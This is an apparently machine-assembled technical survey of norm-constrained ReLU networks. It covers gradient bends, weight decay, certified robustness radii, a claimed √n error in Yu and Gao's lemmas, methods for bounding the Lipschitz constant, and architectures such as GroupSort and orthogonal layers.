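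A limit on each bend only loosely limits the sum of the bends. Suppose a hidden layer has 784 units and c = 0.3. Every output weight has size 0.3/28, so the output row has length 0.3. Half of the first-layer rows have length 0.3 in one direction, and the other half have the same length in the opposite direction. Each unit then changes the slope by only 0.0032, so neighbouring faces meet at about 179.8 degrees. But the biases are unconstrained, so they can place all 784 creases within a tiny distance of one another. Across that narrow band, the slope goes from −1.26 to 1.26. At scales much larger than the band, the surface appears to have a single corner of about 77 degrees, although no angle between adjacent faces comes near the 174.8-degree limit.

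Training may well produce something like this. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018) reports that in networks with one input, the bends of different units move and line up during training, and the network then behaves like a simple function with few pieces. This casts doubt on the assumption that trained weights are random values near a minimum. Even if no two creases coincide exactly, the faces between them may be so thin that they barely affect the function.

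More units also mean more bends. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) expect each unit to add, on average, a constant number of linear regions along a line through the input space, so such a line crosses many bends when the network is wide. In the worst case, the slope builds up across these bends to $c^L n^{(L-1)/2}$, which is √n times the limit on the change in slope at a single bend.

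The angle, like the Lipschitz constant, depends on the scale of the output. Shrinking every layer's weights, with matching changes to the biases, can bring any network within any row limit and push its angles towards 180 degrees without changing any predicted labels. Large angles in the trained network's surface therefore don't show that the constraint has changed which function training finds.

Wide networks also tend to have nearly flat joints without any constraint, so a near-flat angle is little evidence that the constraint has worked. A common random initialisation gives each row a length of about √2. In a network with two hidden layers of 784 units, a typical gradient jump is then roughly 0.07, because each unit has a small output weight and the rows point in unrelated directions. Faces therefore meet at about 176 degrees before training starts. The jumps can grow during training, because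 trained weights are not random.

### Weight decay limits the sum of the bends

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared weights, turns out to have a precise geometric meaning in networks with one hidden layer. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) worked it out for one input in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* The argument starts from a simple inequality for each unit:

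$$\tfrac12\left(l_i^2 + \|w_i\|_2^2\right) \;\ge\; |l_i|\,\|w_i\|_2.$$

The right-hand side is the size of the unit's gradient jump. The two sides are equal when $|l_i| = \|w_i\|_2$. Training can always reach that balance without changing the function by rescaling the unit's weights, for example by doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its output weight. The smallest weight-decay penalty for a given set of bends is therefore exactly the sum of their sizes, whereas a row-norm constraint caps the largest bend.

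For a function of one input, Savarese and colleagues show that the least possible cost, over networks of any width, is

$$\max\left(\int |f''(x)|\,dx,\;\; |f'(-\infty) + f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

For a function made of straight segments, the integral is the sum of the absolute changes in slope, also known as the total variation of the slope. The other term accounts for functions that are steep but hardly bend. The straight line f(x) = x has no bends, but the measure is still 2 because a network needs two ReLU units to represent it.

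This penalty does not depend on how sharp any one bend is. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points exactly by joining them with straight lines, with a network of 20 hidden units and with a network of 100. All three functions had the minimum penalty of 4.35, although one bent abruptly where another curved gradually. Joining the points with straight lines always gives the lowest penalty of any exact fit, though other fits can match it, and it puts the corners at the data points. If weight decay is a sensible guide to which functions generalise, sharp corners do not in themselves harm generalisation.

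The following limits hold for one hidden layer with m units and d inputs. For weight decay, B is the penalty, which is half the sum of the squared weights.

| Limit | Largest bend | Steepest slope | Sum of bends over all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row norm at most c | c² | c²√m | c²√m |
| Every spectral norm at most β | β² | β² | β²√min(m, d) |
| Weight-decay penalty at most B | B | B | B |

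A row limit therefore restricts the total change in slope in a network of fixed width. *A function space analysis of finite neural networks* (2020) makes a similar point about finite networks with bounded weights: their slopes are bounded, so their jumps in slope are too, and only finitely many jumps can occur. However, the limit on the total grows with width. To fit one mislabelled example, a network might build a tent-shaped spike of height 1 and half-width r along some direction. The slope goes from 0 to 1/r, then to −1/r and back to 0, so the sizes of the bends add up to 4/r. With c = 0.3 and 784 units, the sum is at most 2.52, so r must be at least 1.6. With a hundred times as many units, r can be as small as 0.16, though the limit on each bend is unchanged. A fixed weight-decay penalty would allow the same narrowest spike at every width.

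For functions of several inputs, Ongie, Soudry and colleagues express the cost through the Radon transform, which records a function's integrals over all hyperplanes (*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, 2019). Hyperplanes appear because each unit in a single hidden layer bends the function along an entire hyperplane. The cost of a smooth round bump of fixed height still grows in inverse proportion to its radius, much as it does for the tent. But a piecewise linear function of several inputs that is zero outside a bounded area generally has infinite cost, however many units the layer has. Parhi and Nowak later studied the same family of functions under the name Radon-BV (for bounded variation), one of several names that *Optimal bump functions for shallow ReLU networks* (2022) lists for what weight decay favours.

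The answer also depends on depth. Ongie and colleagues found a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can represent with small weights, but that no network with one hidden layer can represent with a finite weight norm. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) defines the weight norm needed to represent a function at any depth, but the simple rule that weight decay penalises the function's total bending applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Yu and Gao's experiments used two hidden layers, so the comparison with weight decay is only a guide to their results.

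### Bends in trained networks

Yu and Gao report accuracies for their trained networks but no angles. Kim and Kim measured gradient jumps directly, in networks without a row limit. For *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (Kim and Kim, 2018), they trained networks on MNIST with hidden layers of 1,200, 600 and 300 units and a fourth of 50, 100 or 150. They then drew straight lines between randomly chosen images of a 4 and a 9 and recorded each change in slope of the difference between the two class scores. With 50 units in the last hidden layer:

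| Hidden layer | Units | Share of switches | Mean change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 30.6% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 600 | 45.9% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 300 | 16.4% | 4.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 7.1% | 10.9 |

The narrow top layer made few bends, but they were by far the largest. This agrees with a theorem that Kim and Kim prove for random weights, which says that the narrowest layer produces the largest jumps in slope as the network grows. The row-norm bound also allows the largest bends in this layer. The results match the theory only roughly, though. The average bend in the top layer was about five times as large as in the first layer when the top layer had 50 units, twice as large when it had 100, and five times as large again when it had 150, whereas the theory suggests a steady decline. These figures exclude any change in slope at right angles to the line, so the full jumps may be larger. On the three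 lines that Kim and Kim plotted, the function was steepest close to the decision boundary.

The best evidence that less bending goes with less overfitting comes from a measure of total bending. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) traced short closed paths through input space by shifting a training image around a circle in eight steps. They measured how far the network's output deviated from a straight line between neighbouring steps, and counted the linear regions each path crossed.

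The number of regions correlated only weakly with this deviation in Gamba and colleagues' CIFAR networks, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27. When they replaced some of the training labels with random ones, which forces a network to memorise, the deviation rose on practically every path. With these labels, the number of regions mostly rose in a ResNet but fell on almost every path in a VGG network.

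They then trained ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised and no explicit regularisation. The number of regions kept growing with width. The deviation rose until the network was just large enough to fit every training label, where test error also peaked, and then both fell. The widest networks had the most creases, but their neighbouring faces were more alike and the function as a whole was closer to straight. This pattern fits Yu and Gao's intuition about smoothness well, but the smoother functions here came from widening the networks, and greater width loosens the bound on the angles.

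## How large a perturbation does a norm constraint guarantee against?

If a network under a norm constraint classifies an input with a large margin, the label must stay the same within some distance of that input. For two networks trained on MNIST with a row limit, this guaranteed distance averages about 0.34 and 0.16. Yu and Gao report 9.579 and 4.424, but their proof leaves out a factor of √n. The true safe distances may be much larger than the corrected figures, because the guarantees use a product of layer norms that can be tens or even thousands of times the network's real Lipschitz constant.

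### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the network's vector of scores, or any upper bound on it. A perturbation $r$ then moves the score vector by at most $K\|r\|_2$. For a movement of a given length, the margin shrinks most when the correct class's score falls and one rival's score rises by the same amount. If each changes by $s$, the vector has moved by √2·s and the margin has shrunk by 2s, which is √2 times as much. The label therefore cannot change as long as

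$$\|r\|_2 < \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this and use it to certify individual inputs. If each of the $L$ layers has spectral norm at most β, then K is at most $\beta^L$. With three layers and a margin of 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.71 for β = 1 and 0.17 for β = 1.6.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter version that treats the last layer separately. The gap between the scores of classes $t$ and $j$ depends on the last hidden layer only through $w_t - w_j$, the difference between two rows of the final matrix, so it can change by at most $K_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_t - w_j\|_2\,\|r\|_2$, where $K_{\text{sub}}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the layers below the last. This version is never looser than the first, because $\|w_t - w_j\|_2$ is at most √2 times the last layer's spectral norm.

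A certificate is valid only if K is not too small, but power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore add an error term computed from the last two iterations. The corrected estimate from one random starting vector may still be too low, but with 128 starting vectors the chance that all the estimates are too low is below one in a trillion.

### What a row limit guarantees

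If every row has length at most c, each of the L − 1 hidden layers can stretch a perturbation $r$ by a factor of up to $c\sqrt n$. The final layer contributes only a factor of c, because we are following one output at a time. Each score therefore moves by at most

$$c^L\, n^{(L-1)/2}\,\|r\|_2.$$

Two scores can move in opposite directions, so the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by twice this factor.

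With three weight layers, hidden width 784 and c = 0.3, the factor is 0.027 × 784, or about 21.2, so a margin of 5 guarantees a radius of 5/(2 × 21.2), or about 0.12. This just covers changing every pixel of an MNIST image by one grey level out of 255, a perturbation of length 0.11. Another hidden layer of the same width would divide the radius by 8.4. For Yu and Gao's CIFAR-10 network, with hidden layers of 2,048 and 1,024 units and c = 0.5, the factor is 181. The same margin then guarantees a radius of only 0.014, enough to change about 12 of the 3,072 input values by one grey level.

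These radii assume the worst case that the row limit allows, in which all the rows of each hidden layer's weight matrix are parallel. A 784×784 matrix with parallel rows of length 0.3 has a spectral norm of 8.4, but if the rows point in random directions, the norm is close to 0.6. Trained rows are not random, but anyone with the trained network can compute the actual spectral norms and use them instead of c√n, which can only enlarge the guaranteed radii.

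### Yu and Gao's average safe radius

Yu and Gao measure the robustness of a whole classifier with a single number. For each correctly classified training input, they take the radius of the largest ball around it in which the label stays the same. They add up these radii and divide by the total number of training inputs, so a misclassified input counts as zero. They define a similar average for the volumes of the balls, but the radius is much easier to interpret. In 784 dimensions, doubling a radius multiplies the volume by $2^{784}$, so a few inputs with unusually large balls would dominate the volume average.

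Computing the exact radii would require finding the worst perturbation at every input, which is intractable. Yu and Gao instead derive a lower bound from the training loss for a network with two classes. Here $a$ is the training accuracy, $q$ is the average loss and $S$ is the most that a single score can change per unit of perturbation. An input with margin $T$ has a safe radius of at least $T/(2S)$, so they only need a lower bound on the sum of the margins.

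With cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss, an input with margin $T$ has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-T})$. This curve lies above its tangent at zero, so

$$\ln(1+e^{-T}) \;\ge\; \ln 2 - \tfrac12 T.$$

Adding this up over the correctly classified inputs shows that their margins, divided by the total number of inputs, come to at least $2(a\ln 2 - q)$. With squared loss, where the target scores are 1 and 0, a similar argument gives at least $a - \sqrt{2qa}$. The two guarantees are

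$$\text{average radius} \;\ge\; \frac{a \ln 2 - q}{S} \;\;\text{(cross-entropy)}, \qquad \text{average radius} \;\ge\; \frac{a - \sqrt{2qa}}{2S} \;\;\text{(squared loss)}.$$

### The missing factor of √n

This argument is sound, but Yu and Gao use too small a value of $S$. Their Lemma 4.1 gives $S = c^2$ for a network with one hidden layer, where the correct value is $c^2\sqrt n$. Here is a network that breaks the lemma. Let every row of the first matrix be $c\,u$, where $u$ is a unit vector, let every output weight be $c/\sqrt n$, and set the biases to zero. All the row norms equal c. If the input is $t\,u$ with $t$ positive, every hidden unit outputs $ct$, and the score is

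$$n \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt n} \cdot ct = c^2\sqrt n\; t.$$

For c = 0.2 and n = 784 hidden units, the score rises by 1.12 for each unit of distance, but the lemma's upper bound is 0.04. Giving the other class the opposite output weights makes the margin change twice as fast, so no better guarantee is possible from c and n alone.

Lemma 4.4, for deeper networks, has the same problem. Its factor of $c^L n^{L/2-1}$ limits the change in slope at a single crease, not the slope itself. The proof correctly multiplies by $c\sqrt n$ at each hidden layer, and carrying that through gives the correct factor, $c^L n^{(L-1)/2}$. The error carries over to both theorems that bound the average radius.

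To illustrate the measure, Yu and Gao trained networks with 784 hidden units to tell zeros from ones in MNIST. Their reported radii match the cross-entropy formula with $S = c^2$, so they appear to be calculations rather than measurements:

| Row limit c | Training accuracy | Loss | Reported radius | Corrected radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.96% | 0.3097 | 9.579 | 0.342 |
| 0.3 | 99.94% | 0.2945 | 4.424 | 0.158 |

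The larger figure can't be right because the digits are too close together. Two safe balls around inputs with different labels can't overlap, because a point in both would need both labels. A zero and a one must therefore be at least as far apart as the sum of their safe radii, so an average radius of 9.579 would require them to be at least about 19 apart on average.

MNIST images are too faint for a zero and a one to be 19 apart. MNIST pixels have a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, so the average squared length of an image is 784 × (0.1307² + 0.3081²), or about 88. Since no pixel is negative, the squared distance between two images is at most the sum of their squared lengths. That sum is typically about 176, which allows a distance of about 13. A distance of 19 would require more than twice that sum, and ones have less ink than most digits. The 4.424 figure is compatible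 with this limit, since it requires an average distance of only about 9, but the proof doesn't support it.

In Tsuzuku and colleagues' experiments on 28×28 images, an attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to fool their unregularised network. Their network was convolutional, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it would be surprising if a row limit alone had raised the guaranteed radius to ten times that size.

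The corrected figures are low partly because the tangent is a crude approximation to the loss. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so the average margin must be at least $-\ln(e^q - 1)$. Using this bound instead of the tangent raises the two guarantees to about 0.45 and 0.21.

The table also does not show that lowering c from 0.3 to 0.2 doubled the robustness. If we multiply both weight matrices of the c = 0.2 network by 1.5 and scale the biases to match, the new network meets the limit of 0.3 and has the same labels and safe radii. But even if its loss fell to zero, the cross-entropy formula would guarantee no more than 0.28, compared with 0.34 for the original network.

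These lemmas and figures come from the 2020 preprint. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, Yu and Gao still derive a lower bound on the average radius from the L2,∞ norm, and they now call this radius a global measure of robustness.

### Why multiplying norms overstates the Lipschitz constant

Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

This is the absolute value of x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the product bound holds for any activation function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and doesn't use the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. If we replaced the two ReLUs with absolute values, whose slope can also be −1, the network would compute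 2|x| and the bound would be exact.

In larger networks, most of the looseness comes from misalignment between the directions that successive layers stretch most. The ReLUs between layers can do little to correct this, because they can only switch entries off. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) analysed the case where these directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than the rest. They found that when the layers are wide, only a fraction 1/π of the stretch gets through each ReLU layer, even with the best choice of which units to switch off. Five weight layers have four ReLU layers between them, so the product of the norms would be too large by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. This calculation is only a guide to trained networks, where the directions aren't independent and other directions may be stretched nearly as much.

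Scaman and Virmaux then trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per hidden layer. With so few inputs, they could search a fine grid for the steepest point and get very close to the true Lipschitz constant. They also tested their own method, SeqLip, which computes a factor for each ReLU layer from the worst choice of units to switch off, then multiplies the factors.

| Weight layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid search |
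|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true constant hardly changed between four and seven layers, while the product bound grew ninefold. A certificate based on the product would therefore have wrongly indicated a big loss of robustness.

For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the product was 4.5 million and SeqLip gave 820,000, but a search found no slope steeper than 108. Scaman and Virmaux think the search missed steeper places, but it is unlikely to have been wrong by a factor of thousands. For AlexNet, the product was 36 million, so a margin of 10 would guarantee a radius of about 0.0000002. SeqLip lowered the bound to 5.45 million, which is still too large for a useful certificate.

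In Tsuzuku and colleagues' unregularised network, the median certified radius was 0.012, about an eightieth of the median attack. To find the sources of this gap, they estimated the true Lipschitz constants by searching for steep points. Replacing the product bound with the global Lipschitz constant would have enlarged the certified radius about 40 times, and replacing the global constant with the local one around each input would have added a further 13%. The smallest attack they found would still have been 1.8 times the certified radius.

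The product bound can be tighter than this. Training a similar network to make the certified radius large reduced the first factor from 40 to 1.4 and raised the median certified radius to 1.02. Training that targets the bound apparently produces weights for which the bound is nearly exact, and later designs for certified networks rely on this.

### Tighter estimates

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a single hidden layer, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. The problem is hard because the slope depends on which units are on, and $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on–off patterns. Because of this, product bounds are still widely used, and *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) builds its theory on them.

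The best-known compromise is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Compare two inputs a distance Δx apart. If a unit's value before the ReLU differs by Δz and its output differs by Δh, then

$$\Delta h\,(\Delta z - \Delta h) \ge 0,$$

because the ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1. LipSDP gives each unit a non-negative weight $\lambda_i$ and looks for the smallest ρ such that

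$$\|\Delta f\|_2^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta h_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i) \;\le\; \rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2$$

whatever values the Δh take. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite programme, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices that standard software can solve.

For the absolute-value network, with both weights set to 1 and $d = \Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2$, the left-hand side simplifies to $2d\,\Delta x - d^2$, which is never more than $\Delta x^2$. So ρ = 1, and LipSDP gives the exact constant, while the product bound gives 2.

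Fazlyab and colleagues report that for networks trained on MNIST their bounds almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constant. They also propose a tighter variant with extra terms for pairs of units, but it relies on an inequality that can fail. The inequality implies that two units whose inputs change equally must have equal changes in output. But if one unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −1 to 0, only the first unit's output rises. Bounds from this variant could therefore be too small. Syed and Hu describe LipSDP with one weight per unit, for which the argument is valid.

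LipSDP is too computationally demanding for large networks, and most later work tries to make it more efficient. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's one large matrix constraint into smaller ones without losing accuracy. *ECLipsE* (2024) goes further and solves one small problem per layer. Its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), and its memory use does not grow with depth.

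A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small problem with a formula. At every layer it computes an ellipsoid that contains every change a perturbation of length 1 could cause there. The product bound in effect uses a ball, which discards information about which directions the change can take. For the absolute-value network, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of √2, compared with the true value of 1 and the product bound of 2.

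Syed and Hu noticed that the formula sets a multiplier to 1, although any value between 0 and 2 gives a valid bound. In the absolute-value network, a multiplier of $m$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{2/m}$, so $m = 1.9$ gives 1.03. Syed and Hu combine several formulas because the best multipliers in a deep network depend on one another in complicated ways. They report consistently tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast across a range of architectures.

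All of these methods bound the global constant, which can be large because of inputs far from any real image, even if the network is robust around its data. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) therefore adapts the layer-by-layer approach to a limited region of inputs. If a unit stays on or off throughout the region, its slope there is known exactly, and the bound can be tighter. Estimating a local constant by sampling gradients takes much less computation, but Fazlyab and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee an upper bound. The sample may miss the steepest point, where an attacker would look.

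## What does a norm constraint cost in expressive power and accuracy?

A norm constraint alone does not reduce a ReLU classifier's expressive power, because scaling down all the weights shrinks the scores without changing which class scores highest. The constraint becomes limiting when the scores must also stay far apart, which a low training loss or a useful robustness guarantee requires. ReLU networks are poor at keeping scores far apart under a norm constraint. Networks built from other kinds of layer do much better, but even the best have guarantees for far fewer images than they classify correctly.

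### Shrinking the weights changes no label

A row limit or spectral limit, however small, does not remove any decision boundary that a ReLU architecture can represent, as long as the biases are free. In a network with $L$ weight layers, multiplying every weight matrix by a positive number $a$, and the biases of layer $l$ by $a^l$, multiplies the scores by $a^L$ and leaves the labels unchanged. For example, suppose a network with three weight layers has rows of length up to 3, and the row limit is 0.3. Dividing all the weights by 10, and the three bias vectors by 10, 100 and 1,000, brings the network within the limit.

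In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) call it a misconception that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 make weak classifiers. They point out that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces such a network, which predicts the same classes as the original. As a demonstration, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, until it reproduced 99.96% of the labels.

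### The loss sets the scale

If a norm limit excludes no decision boundary, it can affect accuracy only through training. The usual loss has a fixed scale, on which a margin of 0.01 counts as close to a guess and a margin of 10 as near certainty. A network under a tight limit may be unable to produce a margin of 10.

Under Yu and Gao's row limit, any network with rows of length at most c is a network with rows of length at most 1 whose weights have all been multiplied by c. This multiplies its scores by $c^L$, where L is the number of weight layers. Training under the limit c is therefore the same problem as training under a limit of 1 and multiplying the scores by $c^L$ before computing the loss, though an optimiser may take a different path. With three weight layers, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.2 amounts to dividing the scores by about 16.

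Béthune and colleagues study this multiplier directly. For two classes with labels y = ±1, they use the loss

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-\tau\, y f(x)}\right)$$

and call τ the temperature. (Most other work divides by the temperature, so a high τ here is a low temperature there.) Most software sets τ to 1 by default.

A small example shows how τ can change which boundary has the lower loss. Four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, with alternating labels +1, −1, +1, −1. Each end point holds 45% of the data, and each middle point holds 5%. A 1-Lipschitz function can label all four points correctly by zigzagging between ½ and −½. With τ = 1, the zigzag has an average loss of 0.47. The straight line f(x) = 1.5 − x mislabels both middle points, but its loss is only 0.28. No 1-Lipschitz function that labels every point correctly can get below 0.35. With τ = 10, the zigzag's loss falls to 0.007 and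 the line's rises to 0.50.

When τ is small, the loss is almost linear, so minimising it means maximising the average margin, even if that leaves a few difficult examples misclassified. Béthune and colleagues prove that even for two classes that never overlap, the function with the largest average margin can have an error rate arbitrarily close to one half.

They attribute much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the default temperature τ in the loss. With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small convolutional network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation, dropout or residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). Raising τ increased accuracy but reduced robustness.

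Scaling the scores after training has no such effect, because it leaves every certified radius unchanged. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of scaling by their effect on calibration, which is how well a network's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A trained 1-Lipschitz network was best calibrated when its scores were multiplied by about 1.85. Among networks trained under different limits, the best calibrated had a limit of about 32. These numbers would be the same if the limit only rescaled the scores. Chiron and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the 32-Lipschitz network being much more accurate, so training under the looser limit had produced a different classifier.

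### Moving weight between layers

The comparison with weight decay relied on another kind of rescaling, which enlarges a hidden unit's incoming weights and shrinks its outgoing ones without changing the function. This can change the norms of both layers, so the norms depend partly on an arbitrary division of scale between the layers.

The path norm removes the accident. For a network with one output, it is

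$$\phi = \sqrt{\sum_{\text{paths}}\; \prod_{w \text{ on the path}} w^2},$$

where each path runs from one input to the output through one unit in every hidden layer. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro showed in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) that φ is the smallest product of L2,∞ norms that any such rescaling can reach.

To prove this, we rescale each hidden unit, starting from the bottom layer, so that its incoming row has length 1, and multiply its outgoing weights by the old length. Afterwards, every hidden row has length 1 and the output row has length φ, so the product is φ. No rescaling can make the product smaller, because rescaling doesn't change the path norm, which never exceeds the product.

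For example, take a network with one input and two hidden units. The first unit has incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 1, and the second has 1 and 3. The two layers have L2,∞ norms of 3 and √10, with a product of about 9.5. Rescaling the units so that both incoming weights are 1 lowers this product to the path norm, which is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2.

A single-output network can therefore be rescaled to meet Yu and Gao's limit on every layer if and only if its path norm is at most $c^L$. With several outputs, the largest of the outputs' path norms must meet this bound. The $L$ separate limits act as one limit on the whole network, which is 0.027 for $c = 0.3$ and three weight layers. We can learn little from the lengths of the rows in any one layer of the trained network.

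### Why ReLU networks fall short of their bounds

A network's certified radius depends on its margin divided by a bound on its Lipschitz constant, and rescaling the network cannot improve that ratio. For the radius to be large, the network's output has to change nearly as steeply as the bound allows.

In principle, a function with a small Lipschitz constant could classify most MNIST and CIFAR-10 images robustly. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, measured how far each image is from the nearest one with a different label. For 95% of images the distance was at least 4.06 in MNIST and 4.58 in CIFAR-10. If differently labelled examples are always more than a distance $s$ apart, a function with Lipschitz constant $2/s$ can label all of them correctly out to a radius of $s/2$, so radii of about 2 should be possible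 for most of these images. The function used to prove this would probably generalise badly, as Huster and colleagues concede. But the networks they trained with a penalty on the product of the norms had certificates about as poor on the training images as on new ones, which suggests underfitting.

Huster and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the absolute value function, for which the previous section gave a product bound of 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant. They prove that no ReLU network of any depth can represent this function with a smaller product bound when the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in a row. The gap is larger for functions with more bends, and an endless sine wave would need an infinite bound.

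They extend this limit to the spectral norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm is at most its largest row sum. This is not true in general, since a column of two ones has a spectral norm of √2 but a largest row sum of 1. Still, a ReLU network cannot compute |x| exactly if every layer has spectral norm at most 1. No layer of such a network can increase the distance between two signals. The inputs 0 and 1 are 1 apart, and |x| gives outputs that are also 1 apart, so the two signals must stay exactly 1 apart after every layer. A ReLU layer preserves that distance only if every unit whose value differs between the two inputs is on for both. The same holds for −1 and 0. Every unit whose value changes between −1 and 1 is therefore on throughout that interval, so the network's graph is a straight line there, but |x| has a corner at 0.

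With one hidden layer, the closest match to |x| is |x|/2. Deeper networks can do better by folding the line gradually. On a bounded interval, each of k ReLU layers can turn the left half of the line through 180/k degrees, which shortens it by a factor of cos(180°/k). The two halves end up pointing the same way, with a slope of 1 on the right and $-\cos(180°/k)^k$ on the left. The left slope is −0.61 for 10 hidden layers and −0.95 for 100. A ReLU network can therefore approximate |x| well under the spectral limit, but it needs great depth to do so for such a simple function.

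Under a row limit of 1, a network with four hidden units can represent |x| exactly. Two units compute max(0, x), two compute max(0, −x), and each output weight is ½. This doesn't help with certification, because the row limit's guarantee contains the factor √n, which is 2 for four units, so the bound is again twice the true slope.

The constraint also makes training harder because the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the network. Under a spectral limit of 1, the weight matrices can't lengthen the gradient, and every inactive ReLU sets one of its entries to zero. If each ReLU layer removes half of the gradient's squared length, at most 1/32 of the length is left after ten hidden layers. Anil, Lucas and Grosse identified this problem in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) and proposed a different activation function to avoid it.

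### Sorting, folding and orthogonal layers

Their activation, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it never shortens a gradient. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| exactly using only matrices of spectral norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), GroupSort reorders this pair as (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and an output row of (1/√2, −1/√2) turns it into |x|.

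Orthogonal weight matrices do the same for the linear layers. All their singular values equal 1, so signals don't shrink in any direction, whereas they can under an ordinary spectral limit. Most certified networks now combine orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices with sorting or a similar activation function.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks under norm limits can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Their theorem again uses the L2,∞ norm, as does *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020). In Béthune and colleagues' statement of the theorem, the first matrix must have an L2,∞ norm of at most 1, and in every later matrix the absolute values in each row must add up to at most 1. The first limit ensures that a perturbation of length r moves no single value by more than r, and the later limits preserve this bound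 through any number of layers. This avoids the factor of √n that weakens Yu and Gao's guarantee, but the later limits are much stricter than theirs, since they restrict a row of 784 equal weights to a Euclidean length of at most 1/28.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) caution in *Lipschitz Thinking* that it isn't obvious how to extend the theorem to networks with spectral-norm limits on every layer. They know of no such result for networks with several outputs.

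ReLU can also be rescued by adding a residual connection. The layer

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - 2w \max(0,\; w\cdot x + b), \qquad \|w\|_2 = 1,$$

reflects everything on one side of a hyperplane onto the other side. It folds space like a sheet of paper, so it never increases a distance. With one input, w = −1 and b = 0, it computes |x| in a single step. According to Brau and colleagues, the main result of *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) is that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded, closed set of inputs. The limitation that Huster and colleagues found comes from stacking plain layers, not from ReLU as such.

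Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, made gentler changes. They replaced each ReLU with a pair, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). One of the two is always active, so the gradient keeps its length, and a single hidden layer can compute up to 0.71|x|. They replaced max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, with the Euclidean length of the vector of values in the window. They also added a loss term that rewards a large average margin.

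Qian and Wegman limit the L2 norm of each row of the last layer to 1 (an L2,∞ constraint), while the layers below have spectral limits. The guaranteed radius is then the margin divided by 2 instead of √2, but they found large margins easier to reach this way.

They compared their networks with Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks under an attack of up to a million steps. The attack radius was 3 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 column for attacked images gives the lowest accuracy they measured.

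| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.5% | 7.6% | 87.1% | 8.7% |
| Nonexpansive | 98.7% | 20.1% | 79.2% | 10.1% |
| Nonexpansive, adversarially trained | 98.2% | 24.4% | 77.2% | 20.4% |

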